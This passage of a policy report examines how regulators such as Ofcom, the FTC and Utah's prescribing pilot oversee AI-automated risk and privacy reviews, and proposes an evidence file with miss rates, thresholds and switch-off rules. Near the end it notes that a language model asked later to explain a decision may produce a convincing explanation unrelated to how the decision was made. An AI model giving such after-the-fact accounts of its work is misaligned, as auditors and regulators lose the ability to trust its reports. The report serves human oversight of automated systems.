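techUK, the tech industry's trade association, reports in *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector* (2025) that no service rated itself high-risk for exposing children to suicide or self-harm content. For criminal offences such as encouraging suicide, which are a separate question, the Molly Rose Foundation says that only one of 69 illegal-content assessments gave a high rating. The foundation finds these ratings implausible, citing research in which more than a third of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen suicide, self-harm,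 depression or eating disorder content on six of the largest sites in the previous week.

That finding makes it unlikely that every site's rating was right, but it can't prove that any particular rating was wrong, because it covers six sites together and a broader range of content. Katten reports that several providers with recommendation systems had not explained how they reduced the extra risk of self-harm content.

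The choice of measure may explain some of the gap. In October 2025 Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a House of Lords committee that companies like Meta used to answer such concerns by saying that suicide and self-harm material was a tiny share of everything on the platform. Dawes said the relevant test was what a 13-year-old girl sees on Instagram after she likes a few posts (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). The companies' figure, like a low miss rate, can look negligible even if the people most at risk see a great deal of the material.

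Ofcom also found that 69 of the 104 records did not name the person responsible for the assessment. According to Resolver, 29% of the illegal-content records and 44% of the children's records named someone. Only 56% and 69% respectively showed that the findings had gone through appropriate governance within the company. Ofcom had asked for names in its guidance well before Meta's plans became public, but most providers were not yet doing what its June 2025 reply to the campaigners described.

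Neither Ofcom's summary nor the law firms' accounts attribute any of these faults to AI, and people may have written every record. The findings are therefore better evidence about the quality of existing assessments than about how AI performs. A company that builds an AI reviewer from its past assessments may teach it to give low ratings based on weak evidence.

AI could also make the same faults harder to see, because several are gaps in paperwork that software can fill without improving anyone's judgement.

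| Fault in the 2025 records | What software could add in minutes | What someone would still have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Several harms share one rating | A separate section for each harm | Whether each section has its own evidence |
| A low rating has little support | A page of plausible reasons | Whether anyone looked for the harm |
| The record lists safeguards but not their effects | A fuller description of each safeguard | Measurements from before and after |
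| The record names nobody | A name from the staff directory | Whether that person read the assessment |
| The record has no plan for updates | A review calendar | Whether a product change has ever led to a new assessment |

### What happened to the weak assessments

Ofcom asked 11 providers to revisit their assessments and five to reconsider their risk levels. It took enforcement action against two after reviewing their records, according to Katten. Dawes told the Lords committee that some big companies' assessments had been "far too low-risk at the beginning" and that the companies had since made changes.

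Snap is the best-documented case. Ofcom doubted that Snap had adequately assessed the risk of illegal content on Snapchat, and offered it what Ofcom calls compliance remediation, a short final chance to fix a problem instead of a formal investigation. Snap submitted a new assessment on 1 December 2025, which committed it to a broad range of safety measures. Ofcom saw "significant and meaningful change" and took no further action, according to its *Enforcement Programme to monitor compliance with the illegal content risk assessment duties* (2025). But as with My AI, Snap produced the better assessment only after a regulator had objected, when people were already using the service.

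Ofcom asked only five providers to reconsider their ratings, but it also promised individual feedback and warned of enforcement in 2026. The Molly Rose Foundation therefore goes too far when it argues that Ofcom tacitly endorsed the other providers' ratings. Still, a company that heard no objection to a low rating has little reason to change it, and may well cite Ofcom's silence if someone later gets hurt.

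On 1 April 2026 Ofcom sent legally binding requests to 30 providers for more than 70 assessments covering 43 services, due by 31 July, according to its *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (2026). Ofcom opened its investigation into Meta's assessments in October, which does not amount to a finding, and it has not yet published overall findings from this second round.

If the second set of records is more complete, that would be only weak evidence of better assessments, because better drafting software could have the same effect. Changes in the ratings, and in the safeguards that follow from them, would be stronger evidence. Ofcom also plans to check whether providers assess the risks before they add generative AI to their services, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The largest services were due to publish summaries of their assessments by October 2026, which would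 let people outside Ofcom compare the ratings with experience.

### The FTC, its assessor and Meta

The FTC has never publicly ruled on whether an automated system can carry out the privacy review that its order requires of Meta. But the order's independent assessor gives the FTC a source of evidence that Ofcom lacks.

The assessor's first report, from 2021, covered roughly the first six months of the new programme. In May 2023 the FTC relied on it in an order to show cause, a formal notice that the agency intends to change an existing order unless the company persuades it not to. According to the FTC's announcement, the assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the programme that posed substantial risks to the public. The FTC also alleged that Meta had misled parents about who their children could talk to on its Messenger Kids app.

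The FTC proposed barring Meta from making money from the data of users under 18, and from launching any new or modified product until the outside assessor had confirmed in writing that its privacy programme fully complied. Because that confirmation would depend on the assessor's view of the review process, a company under such a restriction would need convincing evidence that its AI reviewer worked before it cleared another feature.

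Meta called the proposal "a political stunt" and said the FTC had given it no opportunity to discuss the new theory despite three years of regular contact. FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya supported issuing the notice but questioned whether the alleged failures were closely enough connected to a ban on profiting from young people's data. The case is also weaker evidence about Meta's current reviews because the assessor examined the programme when it was new and run mostly by people. A notice of this kind contains allegations, to which the company can respond.

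About two years passed between the assessor's report and the FTC's proposal. At the 1,800 reviews a month that Meta later reported, its system would handle about 43,000 in that time. A flaw in the AI reviewer could affect thousands of products before the FTC acted, so the assessor's findings need to reach someone inside the company who can switch off auto-approval immediately.

The proposal also led to the dispute over who supervises the settlement. In November 2023 a federal judge in Washington ruled that the court lacked jurisdiction to stop the FTC's proceeding, but three years later Meta's lawyer was still arguing that the court alone has authority. If Meta is right, the FTC would have to persuade a judge before tightening the duties. Otherwise, its commissioners can change the order through their own procedure, and Meta can then appeal. Until the courts resolve this, a company in Meta's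 position can't be sure whose approval of an automated process would protect it.

X, formerly Twitter, is under a comparable order. In 2022 it agreed to pay $150 million for targeting advertising with phone numbers and email addresses that people had given for account security. The accompanying order requires it to examine the privacy and security risks of new products and to submit to independent assessments. In 2026 X petitioned to end the order. A company released from an order no longer has to show that its reviews meet its terms, so petitions like this are unlikely to produce a ruling on whether AI can do the reviewing.

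### The August 2026 consent judgment

A consent judgment between Meta and US states in August 2026 takes a different approach to outside checks. Four of its terms matter most for judging an automated review:

- An auditor has access to raw data.
- The auditor's recommendations do not bind Meta.
- The auditor's reports are confidential.
- If Meta carried out and documented an assessment, the judgment presumes that it complied.

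Access to raw data is the most valuable of these. It lets an auditor check the company's list of cases, its definition of a miss and its choice of sample, all of which an auditor who receives only management's summary has to accept. The plaintiffs in the LinkedIn case could not even get the estimated elusion rate.

Non-binding recommendations are defensible, because an auditor can be wrong about a product and a company that had to obey every recommendation would try to choose a timid auditor. But Meta should have to give written reasons for rejecting a recommendation, as the FTC order requires for each safeguard it rejects in a Privacy Review Statement. Confidentiality has a legitimate purpose, since a published description of a weakness could help people exploit it. But it also prevents parents, researchers and other regulators from learning how often the reviews fail, even though overall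 error rates would reveal very little to an attacker.

The presumption is the most worrying term, though there is a reasonable argument for it. Without some protection, a company that honestly writes down a risk creates evidence against itself, so its lawyers will advise employees to write less. But the presumption depends on whether an assessment exists, not on whether it is good enough to protect people. When experts had to write each assessment, having one at least showed that somebody had spent time on the question. A language model can now produce one in minutes, so the document is much weaker evidence of care.

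Ofcom asked 11 providers to revisit their assessments, and all 11 had carried out and documented one. A presumption like this would have favoured each of them, and the regulator would have had to rebut it. That is normally possible, and the evidence would most likely come from the auditor's access to raw data, provided that the states can use what the auditor finds.

A better version would presume compliance only if the company had also documented how well its review process works, so an assessment that no one had checked would not get legal protection. For an automated process, the company would need recent test results and audits, including what the process missed.

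### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is the clearest recent example of a public authority agreeing in advance to reduce human review. In a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

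Human review decreases in three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the prescriptions afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The arrangement begins by limiting what the system may handle, as the FDA's terms did for the machine that cleared cervical slides. The worst likely result of a bad acne cream is also much less serious than that of a wrong dose of a heart drug. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications, though a doctor had originally chosen those drugs.

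These numbers provide limited reassurance. By the rule of three, if the physician finds no bad prescriptions among the first 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 without an error, it could be as high as 0.6%. Those rates may be acceptable for acne treatments but would be far too high for fatal drug interactions.

A company that copied the stages for product reviews would learn even less, because few of its cases are risky. If 2% carry a material risk, the first 100 cases would contain two on average, with about a 13% chance of containing none. The first 500 would contain about ten. A system that missed one risky case in five would still catch all ten about 11% of the time, and would then move on to lighter checks with no recorded misses.

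Basing each stage on the number of risky cases the system has faced would be safer. The company might require a person to approve every case until the system has faced 50 risky ones and missed none, which would take about 2,500 cases if 2% are risky. Even then, the system could be missing up to about 6% of risky cases. Planting realistic test cases could speed up the process. The company should also decide beforehand what would send the system back to an earlier stage, because the system or its cases may change.

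### The evidence file

A company that auto-approves legally required reviews should be able to give a regulator, auditor or court one file that shows how the process works and how often it fails. No authority discussed here has prescribed exactly this file, but its contents follow from what Ofcom found missing, what the FTC's assessor has to test, and what went wrong at U.S. Bank. The example entries are for the organisation with 30,000 cases a year.

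| Part of the file | What it should contain | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The kinds of case the AI may clear, the hard triggers, what the AI reads, and its current version | "May clear changes to how long we keep existing data. May not clear anything that lets strangers contact teenagers." |
| Thresholds and their history | Every value, how the company derived it, who approved it and how many cases it affected | "Lowered from 0.25% to 0.125% on 3 March after an audit miss. Escalations rose from 190 to 250 a month." |
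| Test results | Sensitivity for each type of harm, the number of risky cases tested, and who decided the right answers | "Caught 190 of 199 risky cases, but only 4 of the 7 involving grooming. Grooming is now a hard trigger." |
| Audit misses | How the company chose the sample, the auditors' own catch rate, the upper limit, and what happened to each missed product | "One miss in 300 random approvals. There could be as many as 425 among 27,000. Feature withdrawn." |
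| Overrides | How often reviewers reversed the AI in each direction, how many planted errors they caught, and who lifted their holds | "Reversed 1.6% of recommendations. Caught 40 of 50 planted errors." |
| Named owners | Who set the threshold, runs the system, audits it, signs the legal documents and can stop it, with dates | "Head of compliance, since 1 January. Does not report to any product team." |
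| Conditions for switching off | The results that end auto-approval, who acts on them, and what happens to waiting cases | "Stop if the upper limit on misses exceeds 1% or the latest audit is more than three months old." |

This organisation's miss rate is about 1.6% (425 in 27,000), so under its own switch-off rule it should already have stopped auto-approving cases. Putting the parts in one file makes this kind of contradiction easy to spot. If the audit team keeps the miss count and the product team keeps the switch-off rule, they may never compare the two.

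The threshold's history matters as much as its current value, as U.S. Bank's fixed score threshold showed. The file should therefore include the proposals the company rejected and any argument that mentioned staffing or launch dates.

The company also needs individual case records to support its summary figures. A regulator should be able to pick any auto-approval and see the file as the AI received it, the model version, the score and reasons the model gave, the earlier cases it relied on, and the name of anyone who looked at the case. The company has to save this when the decision is made, and Katten notes that Ofcom expects records to be contemporaneous. A language model asked a year later to explain a decision may write a convincing explanation that had nothing to do with how it was made, and rerunning the same model may not reproduce the original answer.

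Many companies would find the last row of the table the hardest to follow. The organisation already needs about 11 people for the 3,000 cases it escalates, and if it switched off auto-approval, the other 27,000 would need about 100 more. It won't have those people, so a switch-off rule that simply returns all cases to human review is unrealistic. The file should state which launches would wait, which narrow categories could continue, and who has the authority to tell the product teams. The company should also rehearse this for a day or two each year, because managers who have never stopped the system will be tempted to explain away a result that should make them stop it.

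The company should publish some figures from the file: the number of cases, the share that no person examined, the estimated sensitivity and the upper limit on misses. These reveal almost nothing that product teams or outsiders could exploit. The company can keep exact triggers and detailed descriptions of misses confidential, because product teams could learn to word their forms around them and outsiders could exploit a weakness before it is fixed.
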